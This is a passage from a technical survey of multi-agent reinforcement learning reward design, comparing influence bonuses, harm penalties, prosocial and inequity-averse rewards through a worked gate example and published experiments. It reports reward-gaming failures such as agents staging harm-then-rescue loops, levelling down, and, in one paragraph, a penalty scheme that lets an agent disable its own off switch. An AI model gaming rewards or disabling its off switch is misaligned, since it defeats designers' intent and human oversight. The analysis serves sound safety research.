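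A gated bonus needs the inaction baseline both to check whether B gained and to measure policy influence. If the designer measures policy influence against A's usual behaviour instead, the bonus for Open will still shrink towards zero as opening becomes a habit. Measuring policy influence against the unattended gate, where B goes right eight times in ten, keeps the bonus for Open at 0.037 nats.

*PIMAEX* uses a different baseline. It estimates what a listener would have done or expected otherwise by replacing the sender's message with each message the sender didn't send, all weighted equally. At the gate, this compares each action only with the other, so Open scores +8 and Block scores −8 whatever A usually does. A clipped version would average 8p, which again is highest when A always opens.

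The weakness of this baseline is that it depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose A could also lock the gate in nine ways, each leaving B with nothing. The alternatives to Block then leave B with an average of (9 + 9 × 0)/10 = 0.9. Block leaves B with 1, so it scores +0.1, and A would receive a small bonus for blocking because it could have done something worse.

### Harming and then rescuing

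A stepwise inaction baseline replaces only A's latest action with inaction. Combined with clipping, it rewards A for creating problems and then solving them.

In the earlier case, A shuts an unattended gate and then reopens it. With delayed effects counted properly, shutting the gate scores −7 and reopening it scores +7, which cancel. Clipping changes the −7 to zero and leaves the +7. A therefore earns 7 points each time it shuts and reopens the gate, although B is no better off than if A had stayed away. Helping B in the ordinary way, by holding the gate open, earns only 1.

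Gating has the same problem. Reopening the shut gate raises B's probability of going right from 0.1 to 0.8, which earns a bonus of 1.363 nats. Helping at an unattended gate earns 0.037 nats, so the staged rescue earns about 37 times as much.

This is a version of an old problem in reinforcement learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example in which the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back together gain it 1 point, so it can do better by repeating them forever than by collecting 100 points at the goal.

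Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to bonuses that are not differences in a potential, which is a number assigned to each state. The safe form is

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential, s is the old state and s′ is the new one. Whatever the agent gains by going up, it loses by coming back down. Klassen's slides also prove the main theorem: adding a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best.

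Because of that theorem, using B's expected return as the potential removes the loop in the rescue problem but also removes A's incentive to help. If A opens the gate, B's expected return rises from 5 to 9 and A gains 4 points. Once B has collected its reward and expects no more, the potential falls to zero and A loses 9. If A blocks the gate, it loses 4 points and then 1 more. The total is −5 in both cases. The bonus works only if A also receives the reward B actually collects, which averages 9 after Open and 1 after Block. This gives the correct totals of +4 for Open and −4 for Block.

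Another option is to compute the inaction baseline once, for the whole episode. A then earns a bonus only if B ends up with more than it would have had without A. Shutting and reopening the gate earns nothing, since B would have done equally well alone. However, the designer must predict how the whole episode would have gone without A, which gets harder as the episode gets longer. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to compute the results of inaction, even for the short comparisons in their grid worlds.

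Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline when others depend on the agent. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent faces no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. A bonus for gains makes this worse. If A is driving and B is a passenger, A earns a reward at each bend just for steering normally, because this counts as saving B from a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that a default that works for every task is hard to define.

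### Charging for losses and paying nothing for gains

The opposite approach is to penalize A when B loses and give A no bonus when B gains. A can't gain from a staged rescue under this rule, because it loses 7 points for shutting the gate and gets nothing for reopening it.

*Be Considerate* gives the best-known version. In its main setting, the acting agent finishes its task, and then other agents with fixed policies use the same environment. At the end of its task the acting agent receives an extra term:

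α₂ Σ P(V) min( V(s′), V(s₀) ), summed over V

Each V is a possible value function for later agents, and P(V) is its probability. V(s₀) is the expected return from the initial state, and V(s′) is the expected return from the state the acting agent leaves behind. The weight α₂ is the "caring coefficient". The minimum penalizes the acting agent for making matters worse but does not reward it for improving them.

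An example in the paper compares the loss-only rule with two others. Several agents will want to play with a doll, and the acting agent can leave it anywhere. If the extra term is the average expected return of the later agents, the acting agent moves the doll closer to most of them. If the term is the lowest expected return among them, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. Under the loss-only rule, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one agent and the others' gains would not offset that loss.

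This happens because the formula takes the minimum separately for each value function, so a gain under one cannot make up for a loss under another. But a single value function covers everything that happens to one agent, so later benefits to that agent can still offset harm to it, which is the loophole the paper warns about. The paper also allows one value function to represent several agents combined, in which case a benefit to one agent can offset harm to another.

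The acting agent may also be able to avoid the penalty by never finishing, since the penalty applies only when it finishes. The paper proves that this can't happen in the version based on average expected return if there is no discounting, every step gives the acting agent a negative reward, and some policy is sure to finish. Under these conditions, endless delay loses the agent more reward than any finite penalty would.

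### How much weight the other agent needs

The paper's table of caring coefficients comes from a related experiment in which both agents act at the same time. That experiment uses plain reward sharing, where the acting agent receives α₂ times the other agent's reward, instead of the minimum. Each agent has to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each step deducts 1 point, and the second agent loses 100 points if the first takes the key away.

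| Caring coefficient | What the acting agent does | Acting agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Both thresholds follow from the scores. Returning the key lowers the acting agent's score by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting to let the second agent go first lowers the acting agent's score by another 8 points and raises the second agent's by 8, so it becomes worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. A very small weight was therefore enough to prevent a very large harm. All of the pair's gain came from returning the key, because waiting only moved 8 points from one agent to the other.

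A penalty for losses alone could produce the same three policies. If the second agent would score −25 alone, all its scores in the table are at or below that baseline, and a rule that counts only losses would count every difference between them. The two rules differ only when the acting agent can leave the other better off than it would be alone. The 2022 version of *Be Considerate* includes such a case in a kitchen experiment, where an agent that counted the next agent's full expected return sometimes prepared things in a way that saved the next agent work.

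When several agents are involved, putting more weight on one agent's gain can make another worse off. In another example from the paper, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The owner loses 20 points when an agent tramples the garden. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the acting agent takes a longer path. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence to protect the garden, which forces the third agent to take the longer path as well.

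In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) return to this example and to the loss-only rule, which they call "penalize negative change". They run no new experiments, but suggest giving more weight to the agents with the lowest expected returns, or combining the values of people within a group with a voting method.

### What a loss-only charge leaves out

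Penalizing A only for the other agent's losses gives A no reason to help. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* shows how much this can matter. Its agent walks to a goal through a grid that contains large vats. In some versions, a person is trapped in a vat, and the agent can free them only by smashing it. The experiment compared a penalty for damage alone with a bonus that counted the trapped person's gains and losses.

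| Environment | No extra reward | Damage penalty only | Bonus for the person's gains and losses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the shortest path | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Vat off to the side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped layout | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Rescue requires a detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The figures give the share of trapped people the agent rescued. In the first environment, an agent with no extra reward rescued nearly everyone by accident, because it smashed the vat to take a shortcut. The damage penalty stopped this. That penalty measured lost possibilities from the agent's own position rather than the trapped person's, so this isn't a pure test of a loss-only charge on B's return. A charge on the person's losses would not have counted smashing the vat as harm, but it also would not have given the agent any reason to make a detour.

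Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties for changing an agent's options in an environment where the agent could disable its own off switch. With an inaction baseline and discounting, penalties that counted only lost options let the agent disable the switch, because doing so gave it more options. Penalties that counted both lost and gained options prevented this, but the researchers note that they can also discourage desirable changes.

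The baseline also matters for loss-only charges, and the on-policy baseline fails in the opposite direction from before. A now earns 0 for Open and is charged 8p for Block, so the charge for blocking is 7.2 points if A opens nine times in ten but only 0.8 if it opens one time in ten. With the same private gain of 2 from blocking, A will learn to open always if it starts by opening more than a quarter of the time, and to block always if it starts below a quarter. Once A always blocks, B expects nothing better, so A is never charged. An inaction baseline charges 7 for blocking in every case.

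A loss-only rule must also specify when failing to help counts as harm. If A usually opens the gate, an on-policy baseline can penalise A for staying home one day. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) avoids this by requiring both that the affected agent is worse off than it would have been under some alternative and that it falls below a default level of utility, which the modeller chooses. Blocking the gate leaves B with 1 when it could have had 9, which counts as harm if the default is 5 but not if it is 0.5.

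### Counting losses more heavily than gains

A designer doesn't have to ignore either side. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, split the effect of an action into benefit and harm:

expected gain over the default action = expected benefit − expected harm

Benefit counts only cases in which the person ends up better off than under the default, and harm counts only cases in which they end up worse off. An agent that maximizes the total is indifferent to harm, because it will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit.

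Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment 80 per cent of patients recover, 30 points more than with no treatment. But treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10 per cent of the total.

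The example also shows that rewarding benefit and ignoring harm can favour the more harmful treatment. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3, because 30 per cent of patients survive who would otherwise have died. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so a bonus for benefit alone would favour it even though it kills some patients. Clipping the average effect, as in the gate calculations, would give both treatments a score of 0.3, because their average effects are equal.

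Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the expected harm from the person's expected utility, so that losses count 1 + λ times and gains count once. They tried this on a model of dosing for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, based on clinical trial data. Setting λ to 100 reduced the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In the same model, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the treatment's effect.

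In the gate example, the extra weight makes staged rescues unprofitable. A loses 7(1 + λ) by shutting the gate and gains 7 by reopening it, for a net loss of 7λ. The weight also preserves A's incentive to open the gate when the baseline is on-policy. Open gives A a bonus of 8(1 − p) and Block gives it a penalty of 8p(1 + λ), so the difference between them is 8 + 8λp, which never falls below 8. The penalty for blocking grows as B comes to rely on the open gate.

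The harm is hard to measure. At the gate, B goes right nine times in ten after Open and eight times in ten if A is absent. If Open only ever turns failures into successes, its benefit is 1 and its harm is 0. If B's choices in the two cases are independent, Open sometimes sends B left when it would have gone right, so the benefit is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 and the harm is 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. Both possibilities give a net gain of 1 and the same observations, since nobody can watch B respond to an open gate and an unattended one at the same moment. Richens and colleagues therefore assume a causal model of the environment, and where the model is unknown they can only put upper bounds on the harm.

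## Adding prosocial or inequity-averse rewards

A designer can also leave the influence reward as it is and add a separate reward for how other agents fare. A's total reward then has three parts:

r = e + kc + social term

Here e is the reward from the game, c is the influence reward and k is the weight on c. An agent still receives c for harmful influence, so the social term must be large enough to outweigh that reward.

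*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sorts the extra rewards that designers borrow from human social behaviour into two families, one containing social influence, curiosity and empowerment, and the other containing envy, guilt and empathy. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on rewards from both families at once in a mixed-motive game. Jaques and colleagues trained influence agents and prosocial agents in the same games, but never gave one agent both rewards.

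The closest case is *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which gives agents a shared team reward plus a bonus for affecting a teammate's next state. An agent that lowers the team's reward also lowers its own, so the method doesn't test what happens when an agent gains by harming another. The gate calculations below are therefore predictions from the formulas.

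### Prosocial rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent a share s of its partner's reward:

reward = (1 − s) × own reward + s × partner's reward

At s = 0 the agent is selfish, at s = 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at s = 1 it ignores its own. Its choices depend on the relative weight on the partner's reward, w = s/(1 − s). A share of 0.2 gives a relative weight of 0.25.

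In a Stag Hunt, two agents each choose between hunting, which gives a high reward only if both do it, and foraging, which is safe. Suppose each agent earns 2 if both hunt, an agent that forages earns 1 whatever its partner does, and an agent that hunts alone loses 2. A selfish agent will hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt at least 75 per cent of the time. At a share of s = 0.5, this threshold falls to 37.5 per cent, because an agent that forages while its partner hunts now bears half of the partner's loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either agent's share always makes joint hunting easier to reach in games of this type. In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

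They mostly keep s at or below 0.5, for a reason that also applies to the gate. An agent gives up x points to bring its partner y points only if sy > (1 − s)x. When s is at most 0.5, this requires y > x, so the agent never makes a sacrifice that lowers the pair's total. A higher s allows such sacrifices.

Prosocial rewards also have drawbacks. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that a partner's reward adds noise to learning when the agent has little effect on that reward. Groups can be harder to help than pairs. In a five-player game where the player who worked least determined everyone's payoff, the group coordinated poorly even when every agent was prosocial.

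A prosocial reward also doesn't ensure that each agent benefits, because it depends on a sum in which one agent's gains can make up for another's losses. Jaques and colleagues gave each agent its own reward plus a weighted sum of the others' rewards, and found that a weight of 0.85 worked best in both Cleanup and Harvest. But in every Cleanup run that scored more than 20 points in total, at least one agent earned zero or less. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) also found, in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, that prosocial agents with access to one another's true rewards could leave one agent with nothing.

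### How much weight the gate requires

Suppose A now has a private reason to block the gate: Block pays A 2 points and Open pays it nothing. B's expected return is still 9 after Open and 1 after Block. With a weight w on B's return, and leaving out the influence reward, A expects

Open: 0 + 9w

Block: 2 + w

Open is better if 8w > 2, so w must be above 0.25. The threshold for value influence is the same.

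Adding the influence reward leaves the threshold at 0.25 if Open and Block earn equal amounts of it, as they do when A opens half the time. Otherwise A opens only if

w > 0.25 + k(c_Block − c_Open)/8

Let p be the probability that A opens the gate, so that B goes right with an average probability of q = 0.1 + 0.8p. Substituting the influence formula into the difference cancels most of its terms and leaves 0.8 ln[q/(1 − q)]. The condition becomes

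w > 0.25 + 0.1k ln[q/(1 − q)]

| How often A opens | Weight needed, k = 0 | Weight needed, k = 1 | Weight needed, k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Always | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

The threshold rises as A becomes more helpful, because blocking is then more surprising and earns more influence reward. With w = 0.3 and k = 1, an A that usually blocks will start to open more often, but only up to about 65 per cent of the time. B then averages 6.2 points instead of 9. To keep A opening every time, the designer needs a weight of at least 0.47.

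The values of k in the table are within the range that researchers have used. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, the best weights on the influence reward ranged from about 0.15 to 4.8, in games where an apple was worth 1 point. Rewards at the gate are on a different scale, so the thresholds don't carry over directly. A designer could lower k once the agents have learned to coordinate, which would bring the threshold back towards 0.25. Jaques and colleagues instead raised the weight gradually during training.

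The weight needed also depends on A's private gain. If Block gave A 4 points instead of 2, the first term would double to 0.5. A designer therefore can't be sure that a weight is large enough without knowing a limit on what A could gain from harming B.

### Social value orientation

A prosocial reward rises with B's return without limit. Social value orientation instead gives A a target for how rewards should be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea from social psychology and expressed the division as an angle:

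θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns the same as the others on average, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward is

own reward − v × |target angle − θ|

where v sets the size of the penalty. The angle depends only on the ratio between the rewards. Halving everyone's reward leaves it unchanged, so the penalty gives an agent no reason to prefer a rich group to a poor one that divides its rewards in the same proportions.

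McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch, total return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total return | Cleanup, equality |
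|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When every agent had a target of 90°, a few agents collected most of the rewards. All of them were trying to increase the others' rewards, but some agents had to eat the apples for there to be any reward, so most worked for the group and a few specialised in eating. Varying the targets across agents avoided this split in Cleanup and gave the highest total return there. In HarvestPatch, it reduced the total return somewhat but divided it much more evenly.

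At the gate, the usual "prosocial" target of 45° makes A block. In expected returns, Open gives A 0 and B 9, an angle of 90°, while Block gives A 2 and B 1, an angle of about 27°. Block is closer to 45° and also gives A more. A opens only if the target is above about 58° and the penalty for missing it outweighs the 2 points A gives up. With a target of 90°, the penalty must be at least 0.032 points per degree.

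### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion, the penalty for earning less or more than others, in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often turn down unequal gains. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to games with many steps. In a group of N agents, agent i receives

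uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(mⱼ − mᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(mᵢ − mⱼ, 0)

with both sums taken over the other agents j. The first penalty, with weight α, applies when agent i is behind another agent, and the second, with weight β, applies when it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt.

Agents rarely earn their rewards at the same moment, so comparing the rewards from a single step would tell them little. Each m is instead a running total that fades with time:

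mⱼ(now) = γλ mⱼ(one step ago) + rⱼ(now)

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts for 0.32 of an apple.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five A3C agents in Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to clean consistently, and the group earned far more reward than plain A3C agents did. The penalty for being behind did not help in Cleanup.

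Harvest gave the opposite result. The penalty for being ahead helped only slightly, while the penalty for being behind helped a lot, even when just one agent in five had it. That agent used its beam to fine agents that took too many apples, so the others learned to take fewer. The method was wasteful because the group lost much of its gain to fines.

The benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, so a learning algorithm has trouble tracing the damage back to its cause. A penalty that arrives at the moment of overharvesting avoids this problem. This is an advantage over a plain share of the group's return, but it comes from the speed of the signal and would be useful whether or not the agents were inequity-averse.

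Jaques and colleagues later compared their influence agents with the inequity-averse agents, which had scored 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. The basic influence agents scored lower in Cleanup and higher in Harvest. Influence agents that learned their own models of the others scored higher in Cleanup (392) and lower in Harvest (588).

### Why inequity aversion keeps the gate shut

With two agents, and again using expected returns, inequity aversion gives A

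Open: 0 − 9α

Block: 2 − β

Open leaves A 9 points behind B, and Block leaves it 1 point ahead, so A opens only if β > 2 + 9α. This never happens when α, the penalty weight for being behind, is at least as large as β, the penalty weight for being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt argue is the usual case in people. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, Open is worth −45 to A and Block is worth 1.95.

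Removing the penalty for being behind doesn't help at that value of β, since A would still prefer 1.95 to 0. Running totals increase the penalties, because a gap keeps reducing A's reward until it fades. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the total penalty for a gap is about 8.5 times the penalty in the first step. This raises a β of 0.05 to an effective 0.42, well below the 2 that A would need.

Any positive α makes A prefer Block even if blocking gives A no reward. A then gets 0 either way, but it is 9 points behind B if it opens the gate and 1 point behind if it blocks. With α = 5, A would give up as much as 6.7 points of its own reward to keep the gate shut, even though each point it gives up puts it further behind B.

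Economists call this levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-off party worse off, with no gain to anyone else. Hughes and colleagues saw it in a small test called Take apples, where two agents sat in separate rooms and one had twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet collected, but it gained nothing by doing so. Plain A3C agents never pressed the button, while agents penalised for being behind did.

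Inequity aversion fails as a benefit condition because it rewards A for closing gaps in reward, which A can do by helping a poorer agent, harming a richer one, or giving up its own reward. An influence reward would make harming a richer agent even more attractive, since taking away that agent's apples is likely to change what it does next.

### Agents with unequal opportunities

Levelling down is a bigger problem when some agents earn more than others through no choice of their own. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, built versions of two social dilemmas with such differences. In their version of Harvest, five of the ten agents earned 0.5 points per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Any agent could zap another out of the game for 25 steps.

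With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the others. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty. Their weights were α = 3 and β = 0.05, so if the low-reward agents had running totals of 0.5 and the high-reward agents 1.5, each low-reward agent would be one point behind five of its nine companions. Its penalty would be 3 × 5/9 = 1.67 points at every step, more than three times its reward for an apple. Eating would still have narrowed the gap a little, so the agents probably stood still because they failed to learn under such large penalties, not because they learned that standing still was better.

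Under social value orientation with a target of 45°, low-reward agents learned to aim their zaps at high-reward agents, because removing them from the game made the division of rewards more equal. Both types of agent zapped about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game.

Demir and colleagues made three changes. The main one compares each agent with its own record instead of comparing raw rewards:

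adjusted m = (m − lowest m so far) / (highest m so far − lowest m so far)

Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens.

| First prisoner, second prisoner | Payoffs in years | Adjusted payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
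| Both defect | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

In the second row, the second prisoner has exploited the first but still serves two years more. Comparing raw payoffs would make the exploiter look like the victim. After the adjustment, the exploiter has the best result in its range, and the other prisoner has the worst in its own.

The second change gives some agents heavier social penalties. In Harvest, the corrected version of inequity aversion multiplied the penalties by 4 for low-reward agents and by 6 for high-reward agents, on the principle that agents with more effect on the group should meet a higher standard. The third change lets agents use estimates from neighbours they can see instead of everyone's rewards at every step.

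The corrected methods did better in Harvest. Low-reward agents participated actively again, returns were higher, and the two types no longer differed in how long they spent out of the game. In Coins, a two-player game, an agent loses points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Both agents learned to collect only coins of their own colour, and did so faster than with ordinary inequity aversion. Each result came from ten training runs. The main comparisons tested all three changes together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the adjustment itself.

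The adjustment also has a weakness when the influencer controls the other agent's opportunities, because it measures each agent against the best that agent has had so far. If A has never let B have more than one apple at a time, B reaches the top of its range whenever it gets one, and A will appear to be treating B well.

The adjustment also doesn't make A open the gate. Scaled to A's range of 0 to 2 and B's range of 1 to 9, Open puts A at 0 and B at 1, while Block puts A at 1 and B at 0. The gap is 1 in both cases, so A receives −α for Open and 2 − β for Block. A still blocks whenever the penalty for being behind (α) is larger than the penalty for being ahead (β).

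### Sharing costly work

A defender of inequity aversion can reply that the gate tests it on the wrong problem. It is better suited to getting agents that are already ahead to do their part, and the evidence from Cleanup supports this. An agent that eats while others clean gets ahead of them, and cleaning is the quickest way to close the gap because it grows apples for the others. Mohamed and colleagues also conclude that aversion to being ahead makes agents share the work. In two other small tests by Hughes and colleagues, agents with this penalty pressed buttons that gave apples to a poorer neighbour, even when the apples came out of their own supply.

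The gate gives the same answer if A starts out rich. Suppose A already has 12 points. Open leaves it 3 points ahead of B, and Block leaves it 13 ahead:

Open: 12 − 3β

Block: 14 − 13β

A now opens the gate if β is above 0.2. This threshold is slightly lower than the 0.25 required with a prosocial reward, because when A opens the gate, B gains 8 points and A loses 2, which narrows the gap between them by 10.

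The penalty for being ahead is therefore useful without the penalty for being behind, but if it is too heavy, an agent can avoid getting ahead by earning less. With the same γ and λ as before, eating an apple while ahead of everyone adds about 8.5β in penalties over time, so an apple worth 1 point stops being worth eating once β passes about 0.12. Mohamed and colleagues saw this in Cleanup, where a strong penalty made agents with access to the true rewards stop eating. Hughes and colleagues add that other agents can easily exploit those with this penalty, and that it worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

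Combining a concern for fairness with a share of the other agent's return may avoid some of these problems. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents on

u = (0.3 × own return^ρ + 0.7 × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of ρ favour equal returns, but u still rises whenever either agent gains and the other doesn't lose, so the formula never rewards lowering one agent's return just to make the two equal. It also uses future returns instead of past rewards, so an agent gets credit for cleaning before the apples have grown.

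In a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten with the combined reward and in two out of ten with inequity aversion. When agents received the pair's average reward, one cleaned and the other ate in all ten runs. Agents with the combined reward also collected the most apples, earning 0.31 points per step, against 0.18 with the average reward and 0.14 with inequity aversion. In the normal version of the game, the combined reward's lead in shared cleaning was smaller, at six runs to three.

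At the original gate, where A starts with nothing, whether A opens the gate depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.2, the value Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, Open is worth 1.51 to A and Block is worth 1.24, so A opens the gate. The margin is much smaller than at ρ = 1, where the values are 6.3 and 1.3. At ρ = 0.1, Open is worth only 0.25 and Block is still worth 1.24, so A keeps the gate shut.

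## Estimating another agent's welfare

Every rule so far has treated B's expected return as a known number, 9 if A opens the gate and 1 if A blocks it. In practice, a designer has to estimate it. The designer can read B's rewards directly, let A judge B's situation by A's own rewards, infer what B wants from what B does, or count the options open to B. If B is a person, the designer can also ask B. Each method produces a welfare proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of how well B is doing, and each gives A a way to raise the proxy without helping B.

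### When an error in the estimate matters

Suppose A's reward depends on an estimate of B's expected return. After A takes action a,

estimate(a) = W(a) + e(a)

where W(a) is B's true expected return and e(a) is the error. The estimate favours Open over Block if 9 + e(Open) is greater than 1 + e(Block), or

e(Block) − e(Open) < 8

Errors in the welfare estimates affect A's incentive only if they differ between the two actions. An estimate that is 20 points too high after both Open and Block still gives A the right incentive, for the same reason that a baseline drops out of the policy gradient. If the estimate is exact after Open but 9 points too high after Block, A blocks the gate.

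Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an estimate is safe to use as a reward. An estimate may be nearly perfect for everything A normally does and still fail, because training pushes A towards whatever raises the estimate, including actions nobody thought to test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises it.

Bonuses that count only gains are more fragile, because even a constant error can change them if the baseline doesn't share it. With a correct inaction baseline of 8, Open earns a clipped bonus of 1, but the bonus falls to 0 if the estimate of B's outcome is 2 points too low.

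### Reading the other agent's rewards

Most experiments with prosocial and inequity-averse agents gave each agent access to the others' true rewards. This is easy in a simulation, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, for example, have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

An agent that reports its rewards may have a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose A gains 2 points by blocking the gate, B gains 8 if A opens it, and A puts a weight of 0.1 on B's return. Opening the gate is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 to A, so A blocks it. If B triples its reported rewards, opening the gate appears to be worth 2.4, so A opens it. Watching B would not expose the exaggeration, because tripling all of B's rewards leaves its best policy unchanged. Even when both agents are honest, the designer has to decide how many of B's points are worth one of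 A's.

B's reward can also be a bad measure of what its designer wanted. The simulated cyclist, for example, learned to ride in circles, and an influencer with full access to its reward could raise that reward by helping the cyclist circle faster.

### Judging the other agent by one's own rewards

If A can't see B's rewards, it can estimate them from the rewards it would get in B's place. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) built an agent that learns how valuable each situation is for itself. It estimates a situation's value for another agent by calculating what its own value would be if the two swapped places. A selfishness weight sets the balance between the two values, from 0 (only the other agent's counts) to 1 (only its own counts).

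In one test, a robot shared a small room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it survived, and a collision harmed one of the two, depending on their positions. Selfish robots survived longest, partly because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. In a second test, a robot and a person collected batteries, each worth 0.1 points less than the collector's previous one. They divided the batteries most equally when the robot gave itself and the person equal weight.

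The method assumes that both agents want the same things. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not. A robot that judged the cat by its own rewards could raise its estimate of the cat's welfare by pushing the cat towards a socket. *EMOTE* (2023) tries to correct for different preferences by translating the other agent's situation into an equivalent one for the agent making the estimate. If A likes green pellets and B behaves towards red pellets as A does towards green ones, A imagines B's situation with the colours swapped and then applies its own values.

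### Self-referenced social preferences

Mohamed and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. During training, each agent receives every agent's observations and actions but only its own rewards. It fits a model f to its own experience, predicting its reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same model to agent j:

estimated reward of j = f(j's observation, j's action, j's next observation)

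The estimates replace true rewards in the usual social terms. An agent may forget rare rewards, such as the reward for eating an apple if it only cleans the river. Each agent therefore stores its own rewarded experiences and keeps training the model on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns.

Some versions add a look-ahead by applying the agent's own value function to the other agent's next observation. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, even though apples are about to grow for it. The agents use the estimates either to add the social term to their reward or, leaving the reward unchanged, to give more weight to actions that were followed by better-than-expected results for the others.

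The experiments used Cleanup with five agents, Harvest with seven, and a game called Escape Room. In Escape Room with five agents, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If at least three agents pull at once, a door opens and every agent standing at it earns 10 points. The best possible total is 17 points, when three agents pull the lever and the other two leave. The table gives the total return and then the return of the lowest-scoring agent, averaged over eight training runs.

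| Agents | Source of others' rewards | Escape Room | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | −0.3 / −0.3 | 248 / 5 | 211 / 28 |
| Prosocial | True rewards | 17.0 / −1.0 | 1,530 / 0 | 657 / 0.6 |
| Prosocial | Own reward model | 15.7 / −1.0 | 1,286 / 83 | 416 / 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse | True rewards | 17.0 / −1.0 | 964 / 96 | −1,935 / −771 |
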